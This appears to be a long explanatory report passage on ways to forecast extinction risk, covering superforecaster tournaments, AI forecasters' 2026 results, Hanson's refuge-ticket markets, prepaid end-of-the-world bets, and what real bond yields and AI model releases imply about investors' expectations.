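Matheny managed that tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which university teams forecast the same world events. IARPA set 100 to 150 questions a year, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). One was whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013. The Good Judgment Project did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years, as Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015).

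The project divided its volunteers into groups that forecast in different ways, and after each season it invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters. It then put most of them in teams, where they could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. Their later results therefore reflected both individual skill and teamwork, which a fair test had to separate.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, attempted this with data from the 136 questions in the tournament's fourth and last season. In what the researchers call a prediction poll, some superforecasters worked in teams and stated probabilities directly, and the project graded each person with the Brier score. Other superforecasters traded alone, for play money, in a market that used Hanson's rule with *b* set to 250. There were also two larger groups of ordinary participants, of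 which one used the poll and the other used the market. Over the tournament's four seasons, half of all questions were open for less than 82 days.

These are the Brier scores of each group's combined forecast, converted from Brier's original scale to the usual one from 0 to 1.

| Method | Superforecasters | Ordinary participants |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.087 (122 people) | 0.108 (404 people) |
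| Prediction poll | 0.078 (139 people) | 0.102 (430 people) |

Superforecasters had about 21% less error than ordinary participants, even though ordinary participants outnumbered them three to one. Polls did slightly better than markets, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. These results suggest that a research group should worry more about whom it recruits than about whether to use a market or a poll. One weakness is that many superforecasters chose which method to use, whereas the project assigned ordinary participants to a method at random.

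The comparison with intelligence analysts is weaker. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community, and it is unclear how many of its traders specialized in the questions they bet on.

### Markets against polls, and the role of averaging

The older evidence for markets looks more impressive, but it comes from comparisons with opinion polls. Berg and colleagues compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on US elections, with 964 opinion polls from five presidential races between 1988 and 2004. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), the market was closer to the result 74% of the time and also outperformed polls more than 100 days before the vote. Opinion polls ask people how they would vote now, while traders bet on what will happen on election day. The market's advantage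 disappeared against prediction polls, which ask people to forecast the event itself.

How a market matches its traders also affects its accuracy. In its third season, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people either to a market that used Hanson's rule or to one where they traded only with each other. Over 147 questions, the market with Hanson's rule was more accurate, especially when few people were trading. Hanson had designed the rule for markets with few traders, and a market on an obscure catastrophe would probably be one of them.

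The polls relied on some statistical help. The project's formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. If the average is *p*, the adjusted forecast is

*p*^*a* / [*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*]

The project set *a* at 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns 70% into 78%. The reasoning is that each person has only part of the evidence, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its average member. The superforecasters' forecasts needed little adjustment. A plain average of them would have scored about 0.086 on the scale used in the table, almost the same as their market's score.

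Adjustments of this kind are risky for extinction forecasts. The project could tune *a* because it had hundreds of resolved questions about troop withdrawals and treaties, but nobody has resolved extinction questions to tune it on. A researcher who applied the same formula to a panel's estimate of 5% would lower it to 1.2% without any evidence that the lower figure was more accurate.

### AI forecasters in 2026

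AI systems have now roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions generated from data such as stock prices and on questions taken from forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

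Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it has to bridge the gap with a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems might be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

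Copying market prices does not explain every result. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than prices from heavily traded prediction markets. The average of its forecasts and those prices was more accurate than the prices alone, which would be very unlikely if the system had only copied them.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by asking people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. Its staff compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average scores, where zero means a tie:

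| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the gap was a fraction of 1%, far too small to distinguish from luck. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence in favor of human forecasters, but that lead disappeared in the two 2026 rounds.

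A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the best ten, so selection matters as much for bots as it did for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. The best bots also compete well against the public. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, although he works with a company that makes one of the agents.

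These comparisons need many questions, because each event either happens or doesn't. Suppose the true chance of every event in a set is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. On average, the first forecaster's Brier score will be only 0.01 better. It takes about 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Metaculus's spring round compared the two teams on 99 questions, all about events in the first five months of the year.

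AI can help with the shortage of questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and then resolve them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a Brier score of 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 0.149. Since about 29% of the events happened, a forecaster who said 29% every time would have scored 0.207. Automation can supply thousands of questions that resolve within three months, but questions about 2100 will still take decades to resolve.

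### Does the skill carry over?

AI systems already show signs of weakness on less familiar questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. He also says that skilled humans and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. One forecast he counts as too low gave AI a 5% chance, in summer 2026, of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. A single miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias.

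Atanasov and colleagues note that, in earlier seasons, markets in which people traded only with each other did worse than team polls when the answer was months away, and caught up only in the last few weeks before it was known.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose two slow-changing subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and national borders, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

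This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, since some people evidently knew something useful about events decades away. It is less encouraging for superforecasters, who are generalists whose track records come from questions that took months to resolve. Even with 25 years of data, the specialists' advantage was also sensitive to single events. Tetlock and his co-authors calculated that it would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

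### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme losses

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and Tetlock himself raised a different objection in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They argued that skill at yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of skill at judging losses with no clear upper limit. A forecaster who is wrong about whether a war will start loses a fixed number of points, however many people die in it.

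Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance that an epidemic will kill more than a million people next year. The first thinks epidemics become four times rarer with each doubling of the death toll, while the second thinks they become only 2.14 times rarer. About thirteen doublings separate a million deaths from eight billion, so if an epidemic does pass a million deaths, the first forecaster would put the chance that it kills everyone at 1 in 64 million, and the second at about 1 in 20,000. A tournament that asked only about the million-death threshold would give them identical scores whatever happened, so it could never show which of them was right.

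Organisers can partly address this by asking about several thresholds, such as 10 million and 100 million deaths. Extinction is a yes-or-no event, so a forecaster can give it a probability in the usual way. But they can't get feedback at the top of the scale, where the two forecasters disagree most.

The dispute sharpened in 2022, when Taleb and two co-authors criticised using tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2023) replied in *False dichotomy alert* that this had never been the purpose of superforecasting. They had wanted to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that resolved quickly. They also argued that Taleb's preference for strong precautions must rest on some judgement of how likely the disasters are, even if he doesn't state it. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to do without probabilities, since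 no government can take every possible precaution. But Tetlock and his co-authors conceded that it was unclear how much their methods could improve judgements about rare events.

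## Refuge tickets and prepaid bets on the end of the world

A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2100 is worthless to buyers, because nobody would be alive to pay or be paid. Sellers keep the buyers' money whatever happens. The price would therefore fall to almost nothing even if every trader thought extinction likely.

According to the blog post *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, this is probably a large part of why the big prediction-market sites Polymarket and Kalshi list no contracts on extinction. The same problem can distort prices on events that only affect the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 9% chance that China invades Taiwan this year and a 3% chance that AI kills everyone, and that an invasion would cut the risk from AI to 0.2% by stopping the production of advanced chips. A trader who ignores outcomes in which she is dead should price a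 contract on the invasion at its probability *given that humanity survives*, which is 9% × 0.998/0.97, or about 9.3%. The distortion is tiny here, but it grows with the risk of extinction before the contract closes.

To avoid the payoff problem, someone has to give the pessimist something valuable before the world ends. Hanson proposed selling places in a shelter. The economist Bryan Caplan has paid pessimists cash in advance.

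### Tickets to a shelter

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) had argued for refuges in which a small group could survive a disaster and start again. He assumed that humanity would need at least a hundred survivors living near each other. In an illustrative model based on deaths in past wars, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone was less than 1 in 3 million a year, but the chance of one that left fewer than a hundred people was 1 in 500,000. Most of the extinction risk in the model therefore came from disasters that left a few survivors, and in those a refuge could prevent extinction.

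Hanson added the market at the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 conference and described it in the blog post *Refuge Markets*. He imagined a refuge hidden in a mine and stocked with years of food and power. Forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers would live there with ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and the doors would open every six months. He included the hunter-gatherers for their skills, since a hundred survivors could not run factories and perhaps not even farms.

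A refuge ticket would give its holder the right to one of the amateur places for a stated period. Organisers would auction the tickets years ahead, and people could then trade them. A trader who feared a disaster would have a reason to buy, because she could benefit before it happened, either by using the ticket herself or by selling it at a profit once others became worried too.

Hanson wanted the tickets to show which situations were dangerous, so he proposed making them conditional. One ticket might be valid on a certain date only if the United States and Russia had just broken off diplomatic relations. Its price would depend on both the chance of such a break and the chance that a disaster followed. To separate the two, he proposed matching each refuge with an ordinary resort and selling resort tickets with the same condition. A resort offers no protection, so the price of its tickets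 would depend only on the chance of the break and the value of the stay.

### From a ticket price to a probability

Let *t* be the chance of the trigger event, *d* the chance of a disaster after it, *s* the value of an ordinary stay and *V* the value a buyer places on the extra chance of survival. Then

resort price = *t* × *s*

refuge price = *t* × (*s* + *d* × *V*)

Suppose the trigger has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of disaster after it is 1%, a week's stay is worth $400 and *V* is $2 million. The resort ticket is worth 5% of $400, or $20. The refuge ticket is worth 5% of $20,400, or $1,020, of which $1,000 is for protection.

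An analyst who saw only the prices would have to infer the chance of disaster from them. An unconditional resort ticket for the same week would sell for $400, so the $20 price implies a 5% chance of the trigger. Dividing the extra $1,000 for the refuge ticket by 5% shows that buyers would pay $20,000 for protection once the trigger had happened. The chance of disaster is that $20,000 divided by *V*, so the analyst also has to know *V*. The chance is 4% if *V* is $500,000, 1% if it is $2 million, and 0.2% if it is $10 million.

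*V* is hard to estimate because it combines the value a buyer places on staying alive with how much she thinks the refuge improves her chances. Someone who values her life at $4 million, and expects the refuge to raise her chance of survival from 30% to 80%, has a *V* of $2 million. With only thirty places for sale, the price would also depend on the richest and most frightened bidders, whose *V* might be far above average.

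Hanson revised the plan in *Compare Refuge, Resort* (2010), after a talk to the Society for Risk Analysis. He listed other things that would move the price of a refuge ticket, including interest rates, general wealth, the local economy and the number of refuge places for sale. To correct for these, he proposed using the number of resort tickets that buy one refuge ticket, which is 51 in his example. If higher interest rates cut both prices by a third, the ratio would still be 51. Changes in wealth are less certain to cancel out, because people who become richer may increase their spending on safety faster than on cheap rooms.

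The ratio is most useful for comparing policies. Hanson imagined officials considering a geoengineering programme, which would deliberately alter the climate. Suppose one refuge ticket costs 51 resort tickets if both are valid only without the programme, and 26 if both are valid only with it. The ratio is 1 + *dV*/*s*, so *dV*/*s* falls from 50 to 25. If *V* and *s* are the same in both cases, the chance of disaster is half as high with the programme, whatever the value of *V*. But officials might start the programme only if the climate had already become dangerous, and refuge tickets could then be expensive even if the programme helped.

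### Would anyone honour the tickets?

A reader of the 2008 post objected that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate the tickets, and judges might not enforce the contracts. Hanson's chapter supports this worry. He had written that in a severe crisis a judge might take a bribe to save his life, and that people might stop trusting bank accounts and paper money. He had also suggested that refuges might have to be isolated, well defended or secret, but the 2010 design, a cheap hotel near an airport with a refuge dug below it, has none of these features.

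Hanson replied that prices are useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets. If buyers expected it to turn away half of them, they would pay half as much for protection. In the geoengineering example, *dV*/*s* would fall from 50 to 25 without the programme and from 25 to 12.5 with it, so the programme would still be associated with half the risk. The comparison would mislead officials only if the policy changed the chance that the refuge honoured its tickets. This is a good answer for geoengineering, but it is weaker for comparing different trigger events, because a government is more likely to seize shelters when it expects a nuclear war than when it expects a bad harvest.

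Some ticket holders might not reach the refuge in time, so Hanson proposed that organisers sell several tickets for each place, ranked by priority, and give empty places to holders of the next rank. But he did not know how to correct for changes in the local supply of places, or how to combine prices from different pairs of refuges and resorts.

The tickets also cover only some disasters. Fox pointed out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that they are relevant only if shelters help and people have time to reach them. *More on Foreseeing Existential Risks* (2011) gives the example of an underground bomb shelter in a flood. Suppose the trigger in the earlier example brings a 1% chance of a disaster that people in the refuge would survive, and a further 3% chance of one that would kill them too. The second disaster adds nothing to the price of the refuge ticket, so an analyst using that price would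 estimate the total risk at 1% when it is 4%.

How much this matters depends on the danger. In Hanson's model of war deaths, most extinctions came from disasters in which a refuge could help. Some AI researchers fear a system that would kill everyone deliberately, and a refuge would be little use against that.

### Betting on near misses

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the payoff problem was not the main difficulty. He noted in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that people might survive many of these disasters, or live for a while before dying out, as in a nuclear winter. He worried more about which traders would lose money. Someone who overestimates a risk and keeps betting on it gradually goes broke, while someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then.

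Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and a trader sells insurance against it as if the chance were 0.1%. He has a 61% chance of going fifty years without a loss. If he does, he will have collected fifty premiums, and his record will look better than that of anyone who judged the risk correctly and bought from him. A market works by moving money from people who are wrong to people who are right, but here it would usually move money the other way for a whole career.

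Like Beard and colleagues, Armstrong suggested markets in near misses instead. His examples included asteroids passing inside the Moon's orbit, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological materials. People survive these events, and the events recur, so both optimists and pessimists would lose money when they were wrong. If an event had a 10% chance of happening each year, nearly every trader who dismissed the risk would lose money within fifty years.

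The idea has some support from risk analysis. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo, who argued for counting near misses when disasters are too rare. In their example, asteroids of a certain size have a 0.004 chance of hitting the Earth each year. A century of records would then contain no impact about two times out of three, and an analyst who looked only at impacts might conclude there was no danger. Counting close passes would correct that mistake. The Moon's orbit is about 60 times as wide as the Earth, so a target of that width has about 3,600 times the area. If the Earth's gravity is ignored, a 0.004 chance of impact implies about 15 passes inside the Moon's orbit every year.

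Researchers can therefore use geometry to estimate the risk of an asteroid disaster from near misses, but no such calculation exists for wars. A market might forecast conventional wars involving nuclear powers very well, which would improve one part of the estimate. Someone would still have to judge how many of those wars would turn nuclear and how many of the nuclear wars would end civilisation, and that is the hardest part. Contracts on a single nuclear detonation would also leave the second question to judgement.

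### Paying the pessimist in advance

Caplan's method needs no shelter. The optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist pays back more if the world still exists on an agreed date. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) announced the best-known example. In January 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth.

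It is tempting to read 2-to-1 odds as a belief that doom has a 50% chance, but this ignores thirteen years of interest. Suppose Caplan wants a return of *r* a year after inflation for parting with his money, and *p* is the chance that the world ends. He breaks even when

200 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × (1 + *r*)^13

This gives a *p* of about 35% at a real return of 2%, 17% at 4%, and about 6% at 5%. The terms would therefore suit an optimist who thought doom had a one-in-three chance, as well as one who thought it ridiculous.

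Even this overstates what we can infer from the terms, because the calculation assumes that Caplan could have benefited from the $100 before the world ended, for example by spending it in 2017. If he would have saved it until 2030, extinction would destroy his savings as well as Yudkowsky's debt. The bet is then better than saving at 2% and worse than saving at 6%, whatever the chance of extinction. Caplan noticed this and described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in thirteen years.

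Yudkowsky's side has the same feature. A bank could not collect after the end of the world either, so he should prefer a bank loan at any real rate below 5.5%, whether he gives doom a 1% chance or a 90% chance. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments on Caplan's original post how the bet differed from any other loan. He allowed that it might be worthwhile as a way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record. (If a loan is an implicit bet on survival, so is a government bond, and economists have looked for fear of extinction in bond yields.)

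Yudkowsky told the same readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. In 2016 he had lost bets of several thousand dollars against AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and against Donald Trump's election. Caplan had won all his bets, and Yudkowsky joked that he would exploit this record by getting Caplan to bet that the world would survive.

One reader described an older bet with Yudkowsky that is more informative, because interest matters much less at odds of a hundred to one. In 2008 the reader paid him $10 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. At a real return of 5%, $10 grows to only $43 in thirty years, so if Yudkowsky meant to profit, he must have put the chance of having to pay at no more than about 4%. But a low figure could also mean that he expected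 nobody to build such an AI for a long time, and he may not have thought hard about a $10 bet.

### The bets with Greg Colbourn

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made larger bets. He expected artificial general intelligence within five years and gave it about a 90% chance of causing doom. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the risk of human extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year. Grilo gave PauseAI €10,000, and Colbourn promised €20,000 in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027.

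In March 2025 a donor who writes as Bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch under a similar arrangement, with repayment in two instalments. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reported paying Colbourn $250. All repayments in the table rise with inflation, so the last column gives the real interest rate that the pessimist pays if the world survives.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if humanity survives | Real interest rate per year |
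|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
| Bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | At least 19% |

The bets do not all cover the same event. Colbourn owes Bruce nothing if the world's population has fallen to a billion or less, so a nuclear war or an epidemic could cancel the debt even if humanity later recovered. The debt was the first to come due, in July 2026, when more than eight billion people were alive.

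Readers of Grilo's post told Colbourn to borrow elsewhere because his rates were so high. One estimated he could borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might become more expensive. He also had reasons to bet that had little to do with the odds. He wanted to draw attention to the danger, and he thought having money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than having twice as much in 2028. If the world survived, he expected his investments to more than double.

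The optimist's main worry is default. Grilo expected to earn 5% a year after inflation on shares, so over the life of the bet he needed at least €12,000 of the €20,000 to do better than investing in shares. He expected 90% of the potential benefits, based on what he knew of Colbourn, but a stranger would have less information to judge by. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that a borrower who strongly believes in doom may be less reliable, since someone who expects to be dead by the due date has little reason to keep money or protect his reputation. Bruce published a legal template for such agreements, hoping to make them easier to enforce, but a court can't recover money that the borrower has already spent.

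Collateral would protect the optimist but leave the pessimist with nothing to gain. Suppose a pessimist has €50,000 and receives €10,000. If he sets aside €20,000 for repayment, he has only €40,000 to spend before the end, less than if he had never made the bet. If he spends all €60,000, he can't repay unless he earns the money back. Several of Grilo's readers made versions of this argument, and one credited it to Yudkowsky. It is a serious flaw in the method, because the bet benefits a pessimist financially only if he runs down his savings, and an optimist should refuse to lend to someone who is doing that.

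Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, and infers that such believers do not take their own view seriously. This would be a fair challenge to someone certain of doom by 2030, but Colbourn told Grilo's readers that he gave humanity roughly even odds of surviving, so he also had about an even chance of having to live with his debts. Lenders also limit how much anyone can borrow, and a person who hopes to prevent a catastrophe may not want to spend the time on holiday. Fox argues that a young person who saves nothing for retirement may expect extinction, or a utopia in which money is useless, but that most people who fail to save are just improvident.

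Tying payments to the value of shares could remove some of the ambiguity. Fox and Hanson have bet on which kind of AI will first overtake humans, and the loser will pay whatever $3,000 invested in American shares at the start is worth by then. Bruce suggested using shares in future agreements with Colbourn. If Caplan had handed over one share and Yudkowsky had promised two, neither would have needed to guess the return on shares up to 2030. Caplan would still have to allow for default, and a promise of two shares for one could still come from either someone who expects the world to end or someone who badly needs money now.

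## Reading extinction risk from bond yields

Anyone who lends money to a government by buying a thirty-year bond expects somebody to be alive to collect in thirty years. Investors hold many trillions of dollars in US government bonds (Treasuries), so the prices of these bonds reflect far more people and money than Caplan's bets do. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that these investors would demand much higher interest if they expected AI to transform the world soon.

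The argument is that people save less if they expect humanity to die out soon, because nobody will be left to spend the money, or if they expect AI to make them enormously rich, because an extra dollar will mean little to them later. Borrowers then have to offer a higher real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation, to attract the remaining savings. The clearest measure of this rate is the yield, or annual return, on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the US, these bonds are called TIPS.

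### The formula

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend a little less this year and lend the money for a year at a real rate *r*. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth *C*^(−γ) to someone whose consumption is *C*. The number γ measures her risk aversion, and the higher it is, the faster extra money loses its value as she gets richer. She keeps lending until the cost today equals the expected benefit next year:

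*C*₀^(−γ) = *e*^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + *r*) × E[*C*₁^(−γ)]

Here ρ is her impatience, δ is the chance that humanity dies out during the year, and E means the expected value if it survives. If growth in consumption follows a bell curve with mean *g* and standard deviation *s*, taking logarithms of both sides gives approximately

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g* − ½γ²*s*²

The real rate equals impatience, plus the annual extinction hazard, plus risk aversion times expected growth, minus a term for uncertainty. Uncertainty lowers the rate because a bad year hurts people more than an equally good year helps them, so they save as a precaution.

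Chow and his co-authors set impatience at 1%, risk aversion at 1 and ordinary growth at 1.8% a year. If growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the uncertainty term is 0.02% and the real rate is 2.8%. An extinction hazard of 2% a year raises the real rate to 4.8%. The price investors would pay today for an inflation-adjusted $100 in 30 years would then fall from about $44 to about $24, because humanity would have a 45% chance of dying out first.

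However, an analyst could not infer this hazard from a 4.8% yield, because investors who saw no danger but expected growth of 3.8% would demand the same yield.

A disaster with survivors has the opposite effect. Suppose each year brings a 2% chance of a catastrophe that halves everyone's consumption but leaves the government able to pay its debts. With risk aversion at 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone whose consumption has halved, so people save more and the real rate falls by two percentage points. If investors feared both this catastrophe and extinction, each with a 2% annual chance, the two effects would cancel and the yield would be back at 2.8%. Growing fear of a nuclear war that most people would survive could therefore push yields down.

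### The puzzle of low rates in 2023

In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. The thirty-year real rate in the United States rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year.

Chow and colleagues compared these rates with what investors should have demanded if they believed various forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They assumed such AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising economic growth to 30% a year. The middle row of the table uses forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

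| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

They offered two readings of the low rates. One was that investors might be right that transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years, so people who expected it sooner should reconsider. The other was that investors might be badly wrong, so anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise, or could borrow cheaply to pay for good causes. The three researchers leaned towards the first reading, because investors have strong reasons to look for mistakes this large. They estimated that if long-term rates were three percentage points too low, correcting them would change the value of Treasuries by about $1 trillion.

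In their model, yields also depend little on whether AI turns out well. When they raised the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from zero to 100%, the predicted thirty-year rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After fifteen years of 30% annual growth, people would be 51 times richer, and an extra dollar would be worth about a fiftieth as much to them as it is now. People therefore have almost as little reason to save for that future as for one in which everyone is dead.

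The level of the yield is no better a guide. Putting the 1.6% rate of late 2022 into the formula, with the same impatience and growth, gives an extinction hazard of −1.2% a year, which is impossible. Chow and his co-authors acknowledged that simple models of this kind predict rates that are too high, and they relied on the difference AI should make to rates. But a model that is off by more than a percentage point cannot detect a hazard of a few tenths of a point, and a hazard of 0.3% a year would still mean a 9% chance of extinction over thirty years.

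### Do growth and death really affect rates?

Economists had found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates in past data. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) attributed this to poor measurement. Earlier researchers had mostly subtracted an estimate of expected inflation, based on past inflation, from the yields on ordinary bonds. Their paper instead used inflation-linked bonds where they existed, along with professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries.

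When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth over the following decade or two. This supports the direction of the effect, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in changes in rates. The countries in the data also grew at far below 30%, so applying the result to transformative AI requires extrapolating far beyond that range. The paper's current version, retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025, last revised in June 2026), argues that higher expected growth causes higher rates.

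There is much less evidence on extinction, since nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues had to rely mainly on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show what happens to interest rates when everyone faces the same danger at once.

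In some plausible cases, growth would not raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates products that people badly want, such as life-extending treatments, people may save to buy them even though they expect to be rich. Chow and his co-authors accept that new goods could have this effect, but note that the fear of extinction would still raise rates.

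### Yields in 2026

Real rates are now much higher than when the argument first appeared. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). EconoTimes's *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (2026) reported that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% ten days later. Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) gave a slightly higher figure in early December.

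The thirty-year yield in August was about 1.4 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. In the model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise it by 1.1 points, so the increase is about what one would expect if investors had started to take the possibility seriously. But there are more ordinary explanations, and Tipswatch attributes the rise during 2026 mainly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing by governments and companies.

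Halperin does not read the increase as a sign of transformative AI. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he said that a thirty-year real rate of 2.75% was still within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He thought yields could rule out that investors confidently expect 30% growth within a decade or so, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. He also said that AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which probably raises rates already. AI can therefore push up yields even if no investor expects extinction or explosive growth.

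### What happened when new models came out

Because so many things influence the level of yields, changes in yields when news about AI arrives are more informative. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines these changes around 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If investors reacted as Chow and his co-authors predicted, yields should have risen when progress looked faster than expected.

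Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities between six weeks before an AI model release and six weeks after it. The decline usually began before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated the releases using public forecasts on Metaculus. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to show faster progress than expected.

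Many other things moved bond prices in these years, so they used two tests for coincidence. In one, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, repeating this 5,000 times. In the other, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield record forwards and backwards in time. The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the chance of seeing changes at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields.

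| Releases | Three weeks each side, random dates | Three weeks, shifted yields | Six weeks each side, random dates | Six weeks, shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

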